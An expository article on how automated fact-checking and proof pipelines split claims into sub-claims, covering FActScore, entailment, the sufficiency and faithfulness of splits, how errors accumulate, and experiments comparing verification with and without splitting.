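# Verifying how a claim is split into parts, in automated fact-checking and proof pipelines

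## Splitting a claim and checking its parts

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether a statement agrees with a body of evidence, such as Wikipedia or web search results. A sentence from a newspaper or an answer from a chatbot often makes several claims, some true and some false, so a single yes or no doesn't describe it well. Many systems therefore split the statement into parts, check each part, and combine the results into a verdict on the whole. Mathematicians similarly reduce a theorem to smaller results and prove each one separately.

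A program might split the sentence "Because the city cut bus fares in 2023, ridership rose 20 per cent" into "the city cut fares in 2023" and "ridership rose 20 per cent", which omits the claim that the fare cut caused the rise. The original sentence is the parent claim, and the two shorter ones are its sub-claims. If the program splits them no further, they are also leaves, the claims that a system compares directly with evidence or, in mathematics, proves directly. A decomposition consists of the parent claim, its sub-claims, and the rule for deriving the parent's verdict from theirs.

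### The four stages

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) divides a fact-checking pipeline into four steps. Decomposition splits the text into parts, retrieval finds evidence, verification judges each part, and aggregation combines the verdicts. The component that splits the text is called the decomposer, and the one that judges the parts is the verifier.

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced *FActScore* (2023) to measure how much of a language model's writing is accurate, and they tested it on short biographies. Later pipelines still follow its steps. It splits text into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supports with facts that it does not.

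To split a biography into facts, a script cuts it into sentences and gives each one to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, along with some worked examples. One example turns "He was an American composer, conductor, and musical director" into four facts, one for the nationality and one for each occupation. Human experts who revised the output split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

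For each fact, a search component then picks five passages from the person's Wikipedia page. In the basic version of the verifier, a language model receives those passages, the fact and the question "True or False?", and the program compares the model's probabilities for the two answers. The prompt doesn't include the sentence the fact came from, but the human annotators were told to read each fact in the context of its sentence. For example, if the fact "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" comes from a sentence about her winning a Nobel Prize while at the Sorbonne, it counts as supported only if she was there when she won.

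The last stage is a division. For a response y and a knowledge source C,

f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that C supports) / (number of atomic facts in y),

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it answers. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia come fairly close to this. Political argument would not.

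One annotated sentence lists television programmes in which the singer Ylona Garcia appeared. The splitter produced eight facts from it. Wikipedia supported four, including what the initials in one programme's title stand for. It did not support two of the appearances, and the annotators marked the remaining two facts (that those two programmes are television shows) as irrelevant because they depend on the unsupported ones. The sentence therefore scored four out of eight, or 50%. Without the separate fact about the initials, it would have scored three out of seven, or 43%, so the score depends partly on how finely the splitter divides the sentence.

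With human labels, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. These systems date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are only of historical interest. It matters more to a builder that the automated version came within two percentage points of the human score, though only by using different verifiers for different models. One variant was off by 0.1 points on PerplexityAI but by 17.1 on ChatGPT. The error is also a difference between two averages, in which a wrongly accepted fact cancels a wrongly rejected one, so a small error is weak evidence that any single leaf was judged correctly.

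Recent pipelines keep the same outline but change the components. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) follows the same steps but replaces the splitting prompt, because on general questions the original often extracts claims that no outside source could verify. The new prompt comes from VeriScore, a later system that extracts only verifiable claims and leaves out opinions and advice. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the verifier estimates the probability that each fact is supported. If the probability falls in a middle range, the pipeline searches the web. A final step labels the whole claim true, false or not enough information.

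### Why people split claims

Splitting a response and checking each part is slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VERIFASTSCORE* that VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to process a typical 14-sentence response, with 14 calls to the decomposer, 23 web searches and 23 calls to the verifier. They trained a single model to split and judge in one pass. It ran 6.6 times faster, and its scores correlated at 0.80 with VeriScore's. That correlation measures agreement with VeriScore, and only indirectly accuracy.

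Separate verdicts on sub-claims show which parts of a claim are wrong. In *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) worked with political claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and they object that a label like "half-true" leaves a reader unsure which parts are true. Separate verdicts also help with correcting errors. Min and colleagues gave ChatGPT its own faulty sentences to correct, together with passages from Wikipedia. When they added the list of atomic facts, each labelled true or false by a human, a measure of whether the new wording was right rose from 16.8 to 28.3 out of 100. A working pipeline would have to produce those labels itself and would get some wrong, so the gain in practice is probably smaller.

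Splitting a claim also makes evidence easier to find. Chen and colleagues had annotators turn 1,200 claims into yes-no sub-questions, and searching with the sub-questions retrieved more of the relevant paragraphs than searching with the claim alone. Separate queries about a city's fares and its ridership will plausibly find different documents, neither of which has to mention the other subject.

Splitting a claim also makes each judgement simpler. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) pairs Wikipedia sentences with the web pages they cite and splits each sentence into an average of three sub-claims. The best model tested without further training judged 79.6% of sub-claims and 75.1% of whole sentences correctly. The gap is modest, and the two figures are not strictly comparable because the sets contain different proportions of supported claims. Whether splitting makes the final verdict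 more accurate is a separate question, and the results on it conflict.

### Entailment, strict and loose

A verifier checks whether the evidence entails a leaf. A entails B if B must be true whenever A is. For example, "the city cut bus fares in 2023" entails "the city changed its bus fares" but not "more people took the bus".

Language models usually apply a looser standard. In natural language inference, a program receives two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) gives the example of a premise that a woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog. This entails that she is on the phone, contradicts the claim that she is asleep, and is neutral on whether she is walking her dog. The guidelines for one early dataset told annotators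 to accept a hypothesis where the "inference is very probable (but not completely certain)". In a fact-checking pipeline, the retrieved evidence is the premise and the leaf is the hypothesis.

Accepting evidence that makes a claim very probable is reasonable in ordinary cases. A page on which the transport authority announces lower fares from March 2023 should count as support for "the city cut fares in 2023", even though it doesn't strictly follow that the authority's decision was the city's. But the same standard may also accept a claim that one event caused another when the evidence only reports that one followed the other.

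### Splitting a text and proposing premises

FActScore's decomposer splits a text into sub-claims, which should contain only information from that text. A different operation starts from a conclusion and looks for premises that would establish it. These premises can contain information that is not in the conclusion.

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, built a system of this sort for school-level science questions. Given the hypothesis "A paperclip is made of metal", it generates the premises "A paperclip is made of steel" and "Steel is a metal". Steel is nowhere in the hypothesis; the model had to supply it. The same model then scores each premise for truth and, separately, scores the step from the premises to the hypothesis, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of the whole argument is

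(product of the premise scores) × (score of the step).

In the paperclip case, the model scores the premise about steel at 0.995 and the inference step at 0.998. If the resulting score is higher than the model's direct confidence in the hypothesis, the system keeps the premises and looks for further premises to support each one, until no score improves. The model produces all these scores itself, without using an outside source.

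The separate score for the step matters because an argument can have a false premise or a faulty step. An early version of the system generated the argument that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The step is valid, but the premise that animals have six legs is false. To train the model to distinguish the two kinds of error, Tafjord and colleagues had crowdworkers label the premises and the step separately in 3,673 arguments for wrong answers. The good examples came from *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021), for which trained annotators wrote 1,840 trees of argument by hand, spending about 20 minutes on each. Such a tree is valid if the statements directly beneath each conclusion entail it, judged by what a person would typically infer.

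The two operations give different results for the bus fares. Splitting the sentence produces two claims, that the city cut fares and that ridership rose. Someone who wanted to show that the cut caused the rise would look for premises that are not in the sentence, for instance that the city added no new routes that year, or that ridership stayed flat in similar cities that left their fares unchanged.

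The dataset of Chen and colleagues contains both literal sub-questions, which follow from a claim's wording, and implied ones, which bring in context that a fact-checker would need. In one example, the statistics in a claim by Joe Biden were each correct, but they covered different periods and were not comparable, and the claim was rated "half-true". Given only the claim, the best model recovered 74% of the annotators' literal questions and 18% of their implied ones. The test covered only 50 claims and the model dates from 2022, but the large gap suggests that it is harder to find the context a claim depends on than to restate the claim.

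Reducing a theorem to lemmas means proposing premises. For example, the theorem that n² + n is even for every whole number n cannot be split into separate claims. A proof might use two lemmas, that n² + n equals n(n + 1) and that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, along with the fact that a product with an even factor is even. The theorem does not mention consecutive numbers, so whoever writes the proof has to think of them.

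A proof assistant is a program that checks such work. The user writes definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language (Lean is a widely used example), and the program accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Entailment here is strict, so it is not enough for the premises to make a conclusion very probable. The program can check both the proofs of the lemmas and the step from the lemmas to the theorem, but it cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

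### Where errors enter

An error can enter at the split, at the leaves or in the combination.

In the bus example, the error occurs at the split. Hu and colleagues include the loss of causal, comparative and contrastive relations in their list of decomposers' mistakes. Kamoi and colleagues had workers check how GPT-3.5 split 700 Wikipedia sentences, and 8.6% of the splits either lost some information or added a sub-claim that misstated the original. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* that language models sometimes generate sub-claims that deviate from the text. When the task is to propose premises, the corresponding failure is a set of true premises that does not establish the conclusion.

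When an individual part gets the wrong verdict, the fault may lie with the verifier or with the search. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from the verifier that did best on individual facts. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages held no direct evidence either way, and in 17%, other passages had distracted the verifier. In only 3% did the verifier have the right passage and still misjudge the fact. Another 7% involved facts that depended on their context, which is an error in splitting the claim that shows up during verification.

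Combining the verdicts can give the wrong result even when the split and the leaf verdicts are sound. Suppose a more careful decomposer keeps a third sub-claim, "the fare cut caused the rise", and the evidence supports the other two but not this one. FActScore gives the sentence 67%. Kamoi and colleagues count a claim as supported only if all its sub-claims are, so the sentence fails. Hu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the verifier's scores and accept anything above 0.5, because a strict minimum would let one mistaken score decide the outcome. If the cut and the rise each score 0.95 and the causal link scores 0.30, the harmonic mean is 0.55, and the sentence passes.

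## Why correct parts do not guarantee a correct whole

Even a verifier that never made a mistake would judge only the leaves. Whether its verdicts settle the parent claim depends on two entailments, one from the sub-claims to the parent and one in the opposite direction. Call the parent claim P and its sub-claims c₁ to cₙ, and write ⊨ for "entails" and ∧ for "and". The two conditions are then

sufficiency: c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ ⊨ P

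faithfulness: P ⊨ cᵢ, for every i from 1 to n.

Sufficiency means that if all the sub-claims are true, the original claim P must be true, so a pipeline may accept P when every sub-claim passes. Faithfulness means that if P is true, every sub-claim must be true, so a pipeline may reject P when it finds a false sub-claim. A split can meet either condition without meeting the other.

| Conditions met | Every part is true | Some part is false |
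|---|---|---|
| Both | P is true | P is false |
| Sufficiency only | P is true | P is undecided |
| Faithfulness only | P is undecided | P is false |
| Neither | P is undecided | P is undecided |

### When a split meets both conditions

If both conditions hold, P is equivalent to the conjunction of its sub-claims. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, include this equivalence in their definition of a split. Their system estimates the probability that an AI agent completed its task. A language model splits the claim that the agent succeeded into sub-claims that should be "individually necessary and jointly sufficient". In their example, an agent has to repair a function that computes averages, and the claim of success becomes "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". The language model may also restate a claim in more concrete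 terms, and here it restates the first sub-claim to say that the repaired loop processes every item exactly once. The restatement is supposed to be equivalent too, but the function could process every item exactly once and still divide by the wrong number.

Splitting at the word "and" is the easy case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) uses the sentence "All men are mortal, and Socrates is a man". Anyone who understands "and" can see that this sentence can be true only if "Socrates is a man" is true, and that the two halves together give back the whole. *ProofGap* (2026), a benchmark that breaks written mathematical solutions into small steps, uses fixed rules for such cases. "P and Q" becomes P and Q, while a < b < c becomes a < b, b < c and a < c. The last inequality is redundant because it follows from the other two, but each part still follows from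 the original statement, and the parts together still imply it.

Without faithfulness, a pipeline can reject true claims. Suppose a decomposer turns "the update might fix the bug" into "the update fixes the bug". The sub-claim is stronger than the original, so the split is sufficient but unfaithful. If the bug persists, the pipeline rejects a sentence that was suitably cautious. *TriQua* (2026) instructs the language model that judges the splits to fail any sub-claim that drops a condition such as "unless" or a hedge such as "might". Some unfaithful sub-claims are garbled. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compares several methods on sentences about Alfred Hitchcock and John Nash, and one method produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

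Without sufficiency, a pipeline can accept false claims, and this is what goes wrong with the bus fares.

### Why two true clauses do not establish a cause

Splitting the bus-fare sentence into the fare cut and the rise in ridership is faithful. *A Logic for 'Because'* (Schnieder, 2011) includes a rule that a "because" sentence implies both of its clauses, so the sentence is false if either clause is.

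A claim can be false even when all its clauses are true. Schnieder's examples are "JFK died because he was shot" and "JFK died because Chernobyl exploded". All the clauses are true, but only the first sentence is true. Similarly, suppose a city cut fares and ridership rose, but only because petrol prices doubled. The claim "ridership rose because the city cut fares" is then false, but a pipeline that checks only the two clauses will accept it because both are true.

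Changing the combination rule does not help. Any rule that uses only the truth of the two clauses must give the same answer whenever both are true, but the causal claim is true in some of those cases and false in others. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that knowing whether A and B are true is not enough to determine whether A implies B.

A different rule does help with other connectives. "The mayor or her deputy signed the order" does not entail "the mayor signed the order", so a pipeline that required both parts to be true could reject a true statement. *TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a decomposer that returns a logical formula along with the sub-claims, which for this sentence would be "A or B". P must then be equivalent to the formula. The decomposer also lists any causal links in the claim. If it fails to produce a valid split, the system treats the whole claim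 as a single leaf. This trivially meets both conditions, since P entails P, but loses any benefit of splitting.

A causal claim needs a sub-claim for the relation itself. *VeriTrail* (2025) gives the example of splitting "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare" into one claim that the company made the acquisitions in 2020 and another that they were part of the expansion. The corresponding third leaf for the bus fares is "the fare cut caused the rise". Adding it makes the split sufficient, but most of the difficulty of checking the original sentence remains in this leaf.

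### Unsupported and refuted claims

If a split is insufficient and all its parts pass, P is unsupported but not refuted, and it may well be true. In the bus example, an editor who notices the missing causal link has reason to look for evidence about the cause, but not to call the sentence false. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, criticizes systems for routinely treating unproven claims as disproved, and recommends distinguishing "refuted" from "unsupported".

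The same distinction applies to the leaves. When a split is faithful, a refuted leaf refutes P. If the evidence neither supports nor refutes a leaf, P is unsupported, because any evidence that entailed P would also entail that leaf. A pipeline that records both outcomes as "false" loses this distinction before it combines the verdicts.

### Coverage, and what premises need

Coverage is how much of P's content appears in the sub-claims. When a program splits a text, full coverage is equivalent to sufficiency. If the sub-claims contain all of P's content and are all true, P must be true. Conversely, if the sub-claims could all be true while P was false, they must omit some of P's content.

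This holds only if relations count as part of what P asserts. The two sub-claims of the bus sentence contain all its names, dates and figures, so a check that looks only for those reports full coverage even though the split omits the cause. A coverage score below 100% also doesn't justify accepting P, because the missing part may be false. If the sentence makes three assertions and the split keeps two, coverage is 67%, and even if both are true, the truth of the sentence still depends on the omitted assertion.

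Full coverage doesn't require very small parts. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* notes that many methods keep "captivate and inspire" together when they split the sentence about Hitchcock, and that none lists all four combinations of those verbs with "audiences" and "filmmakers". Keeping them together makes an error harder to locate, but a sub-claim that contains the whole phrase still covers that phrase.

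The premises of an argument only need to be sufficient for its conclusion. "This paperclip is made of steel" is a good premise for "this paperclip is metal", but it would not be a faithful split of that claim, since a brass paperclip is metal too. A false premise therefore doesn't refute the conclusion. If the paperclip turns out to be brass, this argument fails, but another may succeed. Similarly, in mathematics, a false lemma ruins a proof but doesn't necessarily make the theorem false. So a system that proposes premises should report a failed argument as "not established", and its operator shouldn't read a low score for the argument as evidence against the conclusion.

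### How far a better verifier can help

When a pipeline gives wrong verdicts, its builders often switch to a stronger verifier. A short calculation shows how much this can help when the verifier sees only the leaves, the parts that are not split further.

Take a parent claim that is false. With probability q, the split loses whatever made it false, and every leaf is true. The verifier then correctly accepts all the leaves, and the pipeline wrongly accepts the parent. With probability 1 − q, the falsehood survives the split, and we assume that it makes exactly one leaf false. The verifier catches this leaf with probability r and misses it with probability 1 − r. Assume too that the verifier always accepts true leaves and that the pipeline accepts a parent only if all its leaves pass. The probability of accepting the false parent is then

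q + (1 − q)(1 − r).

The pipeline accepts a false parent claim with probability 1 − (1 − q)r, where q is the probability that the split loses the falsehood and r is the probability that the verifier detects it if it survives. As r approaches 1, the probability of accepting a false parent falls towards q, the error floor.

| Chance of catching a false leaf (r) | False acceptance if q = 0.10 | False acceptance if q = 0.05 |
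|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.190 | 0.145 |
| 0.99 | 0.109 | 0.060 |
| 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.050 |

With q = 0.10, raising r from 0.90 to 0.99 removes nine tenths of the verifier's misses but lowers false acceptance only from 0.19 to 0.109. With r at 0.99, making the verifier perfect would lower false acceptance by another 0.009, while halving q would lower it by about 0.05. Checking the split therefore helps more as the verifier improves.

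The value of 0.10 is only an illustration. Kamoi and colleagues found 8.6% of GPT-3.5's splits faulty, but that figure does not estimate q, because it includes additions as well as losses and covers both true and false sentences. A split that loses a true detail from a false sentence may still leave the falsehood in place. But q could be much higher for claims whose errors lie mostly in causal or comparative relations, if the decomposer tends to drop those relations. A builder would have to measure q on false claims of the kind the pipeline receives.

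Relaxing the other assumptions changes the total but does not remove the problem. If the surviving falsehood affects k leaves and the verifier judges them independently, the chance of missing them all drops to (1 − r)ᵏ, but the term q stays. A verifier that sometimes rejects true leaves will reject some false parents by accident, which lowers false acceptance, but it will also reject some true parents. Showing the verifier the original sentence could lower the floor, because the verifier might then detect what the split left out.

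### How small errors accumulate

Requiring every leaf to pass also makes the pipeline reject more true claims. If a parent has eight true leaves and the verifier accepts each independently with probability 0.95, it accepts all eight with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The pipeline would reject the other third of such parents.

Eight leaves is more than a typical sentence produces. *Averaging Bias* (2026) applies FActScore's splitting prompt to 10,270 sentences from two collections of summaries and reports averages of 4.72 and 5.03 sub-claims per sentence. With five leaves, the same calculation gives 77%. A pipeline that judges whole paragraphs under the strict rule would do far worse than one that judges sentences.

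Independence is a strong assumption. Leaves from one sentence often depend on the same retrieved page, and a verifier that confuses two people with the same name may get several leaves wrong together. Depending on how errors overlap, the probability that all eight leaves pass can be anywhere from 60%, if no two errors coincide, to 95%, if they always do. King and colleagues also multiply the confidence scores of their leaves, and they describe the independence this assumes as a simplifying approximation.

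Splits can fail in the same way. Suppose an argument involves twenty splits, each valid with probability 0.98, and their failures are independent. The probability that all twenty are valid is then 0.98²⁰, or 67%. If the conclusion depends on every split, there is a one in three chance that even correct verdicts on all the leaves would not settle whether it is true. At the error rate that Kamoi and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5, the probability that all twenty are valid would be only 17%. Newer models probably split sentences better, but a long argument needs a very low error rate per split.

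Experiments also show that longer claims are harder, although they don't establish why. In *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026), models judge whether an image supports a sentence. Accuracy on whole sentences fell from 0.774 for sentences with one atomic claim to 0.637 for those with four or more. For sentences with two or more atomic claims, judging each claim independently did worse than the other methods. Either accumulating errors or the loss of context from judging each part alone would produce this pattern.

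### The missing criterion

Sufficiency and faithfulness are easy to define, but pipeline builders have no agreed way to test ordinary sentences for them. In their September 2026 survey of 121 works, Kekatos and colleagues found no accepted criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. They list this among eleven open problems and propose, as a first step, stating the property in natural logic and testing whether existing decomposers satisfy it.

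Their search was not exhaustive. They queried four databases, followed citations forwards and backwards from the results, and stopped at the end of August 2026. They warn that "we identified no" means only that something is absent from their collection, and that relevant work may use other vocabulary. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* came out after their cut-off and states the equivalence as a requirement, but its system depends on a language model to satisfy it. A way to test a split without trusting the model that made it is still missing.

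Natural logic is a way of reasoning about sentences from their wording, without first translating them into a formal language and risking a loss of meaning. Kekatos and colleagues cite the version in MacCartney and Manning's *An extended model of natural logic* (2009), which uses seven relations between words, phrases or sentences.

| Relation of x to y | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | x and y apply to the same things | couch, sofa |
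| Forward entailment | every x is a y, but not the reverse | crow, bird |
| Reverse entailment | every y is an x, but not the reverse | European, French |
| Negation | everything is exactly one of the two | human, nonhuman |
| Alternation | nothing is both, and some things are neither | cat, dog |
| Cover | everything is at least one, and some things are both | animal, nonhuman |
| Independence | none of the above | hungry, hippo |

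To compare two sentences, the method turns the first into the second through a series of small edits and assigns a relation to each edit. It adjusts each relation for context and combines the results in order. For example, it can show that "Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a poodle". Replacing "cat" with "dog" gives alternation. Inserting "not" gives negation, and alternation followed by negation is forward entailment, since whatever is a cat is not a dog. Replacing "dog" with the narrower "poodle" would normally give reverse entailment, but "not" changes it to forward entailment. The two forward entailments combine into one, so the first sentence entails the second.

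A faithfulness test based on this method could require the edits that lead from P to each sub-claim to combine into equivalence or forward entailment. Deleting a detail usually passes, because "the city cut fares in 2023" entails "the city cut fares". After "no", the direction reverses, so "no city cut fares in 2023" does not entail "no city cut fares". The method also covers certain words that affect what a sentence entails. MacCartney and Manning give the examples "he was forced to sell", which entails that he sold, and "he wanted to fly", which leaves open whether he flew. Deleting "alleged" from "alleged spy" yields independence, so a sub-claim produced by this edit would fail.

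Sufficiency is harder to test this way because several sub-claims together have to entail P, and MacCartney and Manning state that their method has no general way to combine premises. One could join the sub-claims with "and" into a single sentence and look for edits that turn it back into P. For the bus fares, the deciding edit would replace "and" with "because". A "because" sentence entails the corresponding "and" sentence but not the reverse, so the edit gives reverse entailment and the split correctly fails the test. To use this test on real claims, one would first have to work out such relations for "because", "before", "despite" and many other connectives, and MacCartney and Manning leave their work on logical connectives unfinished.

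Long chains of edits also tend to produce the label "independent", which is uninformative, so a test based on the method would reject some good splits. The method has no formal guarantee of soundness, since different orders of edits could in principle give conflicting answers. It also labels "some dog eats" and "every dog does not eat" as independent, although they contradict each other. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019) offers a small extension that fixes this case by considering how pairs of words such as "some" and "every" interact.

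MacCartney and Manning tested their program on a standard set of 346 inference problems. It correctly labelled 70% of the problems it attempted, and 89% of its entailment predictions were right. They excluded problems with several premises, about 44% of the set, so these results don't measure the kind of inference that sufficiency requires. Fact-checkers have since used natural logic for a different step. Kekatos and colleagues describe ProoFVer, which edits evidence into a claim and derives its verdict from the sequence of edits. It beat the next best model by 13.2 points on counterfactual examples. This suggests that the approach can work on real evidence, but it doesn't yet show that the approach can validate a split.

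Any criterion would also need the original claim, P, to have a settled reading. Kekatos and colleagues use the example "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025", which doesn't specify the population, the measure or the edition of the statistics. One decomposer might produce a sub-claim about the seasonally adjusted rate, and another might produce one about the number of people registered as unemployed. Whether P entails either sub-claim depends on what the speaker meant. Even if the reading were settled, a criterion for truth conditions would not rule out a claim that is true but misleading.

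## Deciding whether to split a claim and how to combine the verdicts

A pipeline that never splits a claim makes no splitting errors, but its verifier has to judge harder statements. Whether splitting is worth the risk depends on the verifier, the length of the text, the evidence and the rule for combining verdicts.

### Splitting compared with not splitting

Hu and colleagues ran the same texts through a pipeline with and without the splitting stage. They used 382 Wikipedia sentences from WiCE, 400 political claims from Chen and colleagues' dataset, 184 ChatGPT answers from the FELM dataset, and 396 Bing Chat answers. The Wikipedia sentences and political claims average about 35 tokens (words or pieces of words), the ChatGPT answers 67, and the Bing Chat answers 352.

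GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, split the texts using the prompts from VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore in turn. The three verifiers were GPT-4o-mini itself and two models trained to score how well a document supports a statement, AlignScore and MiniCheck. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported texts, so guessing would score 50.

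| Texts | Verifier | Unsplit | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| Political claims | AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| Political claims | MiniCheck | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| Political claims | GPT-4o-mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| FELM | AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
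| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| Bing Chat | AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| Bing Chat | MiniCheck | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Bing Chat | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

Splitting helped AlignScore, the weakest verifier, in 11 of 12 comparisons, but it helped MiniCheck in only 3 of 12 and GPT-4o-mini in only 3 of 9. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and hurt strong ones. Many of the differences are only a point or two on a few hundred texts, so the large ones matter most. MiniCheck lost nine points on WiCE and GPT-4o-mini lost seven on FELM, both with FActScore's prompt, which produces the most sub-claims on those texts.

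F1, another measure in the same experiments, makes splitting look better than it is. F1 combines the share of accepted texts that are supported with the share of supported texts that the pipeline accepts. Splitting with FActScore's prompt raised MiniCheck's F1 on FELM from 48.1 to 67.5 but slightly lowered its balanced accuracy. After splitting, the pipeline accepted 81% of the supported answers instead of 38%, but also 68% of the unsupported ones instead of 25%. The published rates imply that 99 of the 184 answers are supported, so a program that accepted everything would have an F1 of 70.

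These verifiers date from 2023 and 2024. Today's models are much stronger, which suggests they have less to gain from splitting short claims, but they probably also split more accurately. The direction of the result is therefore more useful to a builder than its size.

Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, found a similar loss when they gave the verifier the correct evidence, which removed search errors. Across five test sets, MiniCheck's average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for each possible verdict) fell from 73.3 on whole claims to 65.7 after splitting. The loss was largest, from 67.0 to 53.1, on claims that require the verifier to link four pieces of evidence. Such claims describe one thing through its relation to another, so splitting them can leave a sub-claim that no longer identifies what it is about.

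Zheng and Lee instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason through the whole claim step by step. The model first learned to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of the correct verdicts. It then wrote an argument for each possible verdict and was trained to prefer the arguments for the correct ones. It averaged 85.4 on the same five sets, but this comparison favours it because its training data came from the same collections as the tests. On LLM-AggreFact, which was outside its training data, it scored 77.1, close to MiniCheck's 76.6 and below GPT-4o's 79.4. Step-by-step reasoning wasn't enough by itself either, since prompting the model to reason this way without the added training lowered its average.

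A model that reasons like this still checks the facts in a claim one at a time, but with access to the full sentence.

### Four kinds of splitting error

To find out why splitting hurt, Hu and colleagues read cases in which the pipeline judged the whole text correctly and the split text incorrectly. They identified four types of error.

| Error | Original text | What the decomposer produced |
|---|---|---|
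| Omitted context | French authorities cancelled visas and deported people because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron | The cancellations and the deportations, without the reason |
| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882 | "The bacterium was discovered in 1882" |
| Over-splitting | A chatbot's answer about a Russian fighter jet | Many small claims, including "I am an AI language model" |
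| Altered meaning | Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the IMF | Four claims that they did not found them |

A split can be insufficient because it omits context, whether facts or relations. For example, one decomposer was given a claim that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong about hydroxychloroquine and produced "Other countries have proved something".

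An ambiguous sub-claim can lead the search to the wrong subject. Over-splitting gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake and adds trivially true sub-claims that can raise an average score. In the World Bank example, the decomposer corrected the claim instead of splitting it. All four sub-claims are true, so a perfect verifier would accept them and the pipeline would accept the false original claim.

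Hu and colleagues then had GPT-4o label errors in a larger number of splits. Human judgements matched its labels in 83% of a sample of 100. FActScore's prompt led to more over-splitting, while VeriScore's more often left out context. With FActScore's prompt, ambiguity was more common in the short claims than in the long answers, probably because a short claim has little left to split.

They also tested whether a language model could repair the splits. The model received the definitions of the errors, criticised each split and rewrote it. For the French example, the prompt shows a repair that puts the reason back into both sub-claims. On FELM, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this review raised balanced accuracy from 57.9 to 67.0 for FActScore's splits, but only from 67.3 to 68.3 for VeriScore's.

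For FActScore, most of the improvement from review made up for points lost by splitting. The reviewed splits scored less than two points above the unsplit answers, which scored 65.3, a difference of about three answers out of 184. The review prompt also lets the model answer "No need for decomposition" and keep the original text, so some of the gain may come from not splitting. On the political claims, review raised the score by only half a point, to 58.6, while the unsplit claims scored 58.4. A review step is worth having in a pipeline that must split claims, but these results give little reason to add splitting to one that doesn't need it.

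### Simpler judgements and added noise

Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Let A(k) be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k, with k₀ for the whole text and k₁ for an average sub-claim. A search misleads the verifier with probability e. After splitting, the pipeline runs several searches, whose combined error is R, and the split itself introduces an error with probability D. Then

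accuracy without splitting = A(k₀) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(k₁) × (1 − D) × (1 − R).

Suppose e is 0.05, R is 0.10 and D is 0.08. If a weak verifier's accuracy rises from 0.60 on whole texts to 0.75 on sub-claims, splitting raises the pipeline's accuracy from 0.57 to 0.62. If a strong verifier's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.90, splitting lowers the pipeline's accuracy from 0.81 to 0.75. With these error rates, splitting can't help a verifier that is right about more than 87% of whole texts, even if it judges every sub-claim perfectly.

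The formula simplifies by assuming that every search or splitting error makes the final verdict wrong, although some errors leave it unchanged. Hu and colleagues did not measure D or R, but they did test the prediction that longer texts benefit more from splitting. They combined sentences from the Bing Chat answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of sub-claims. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine sub-claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six sub-claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of sub-claims never exceeded the number of sentences. FActScore's prompt produces far more, about four sub-claims for a typical WiCE sentence.

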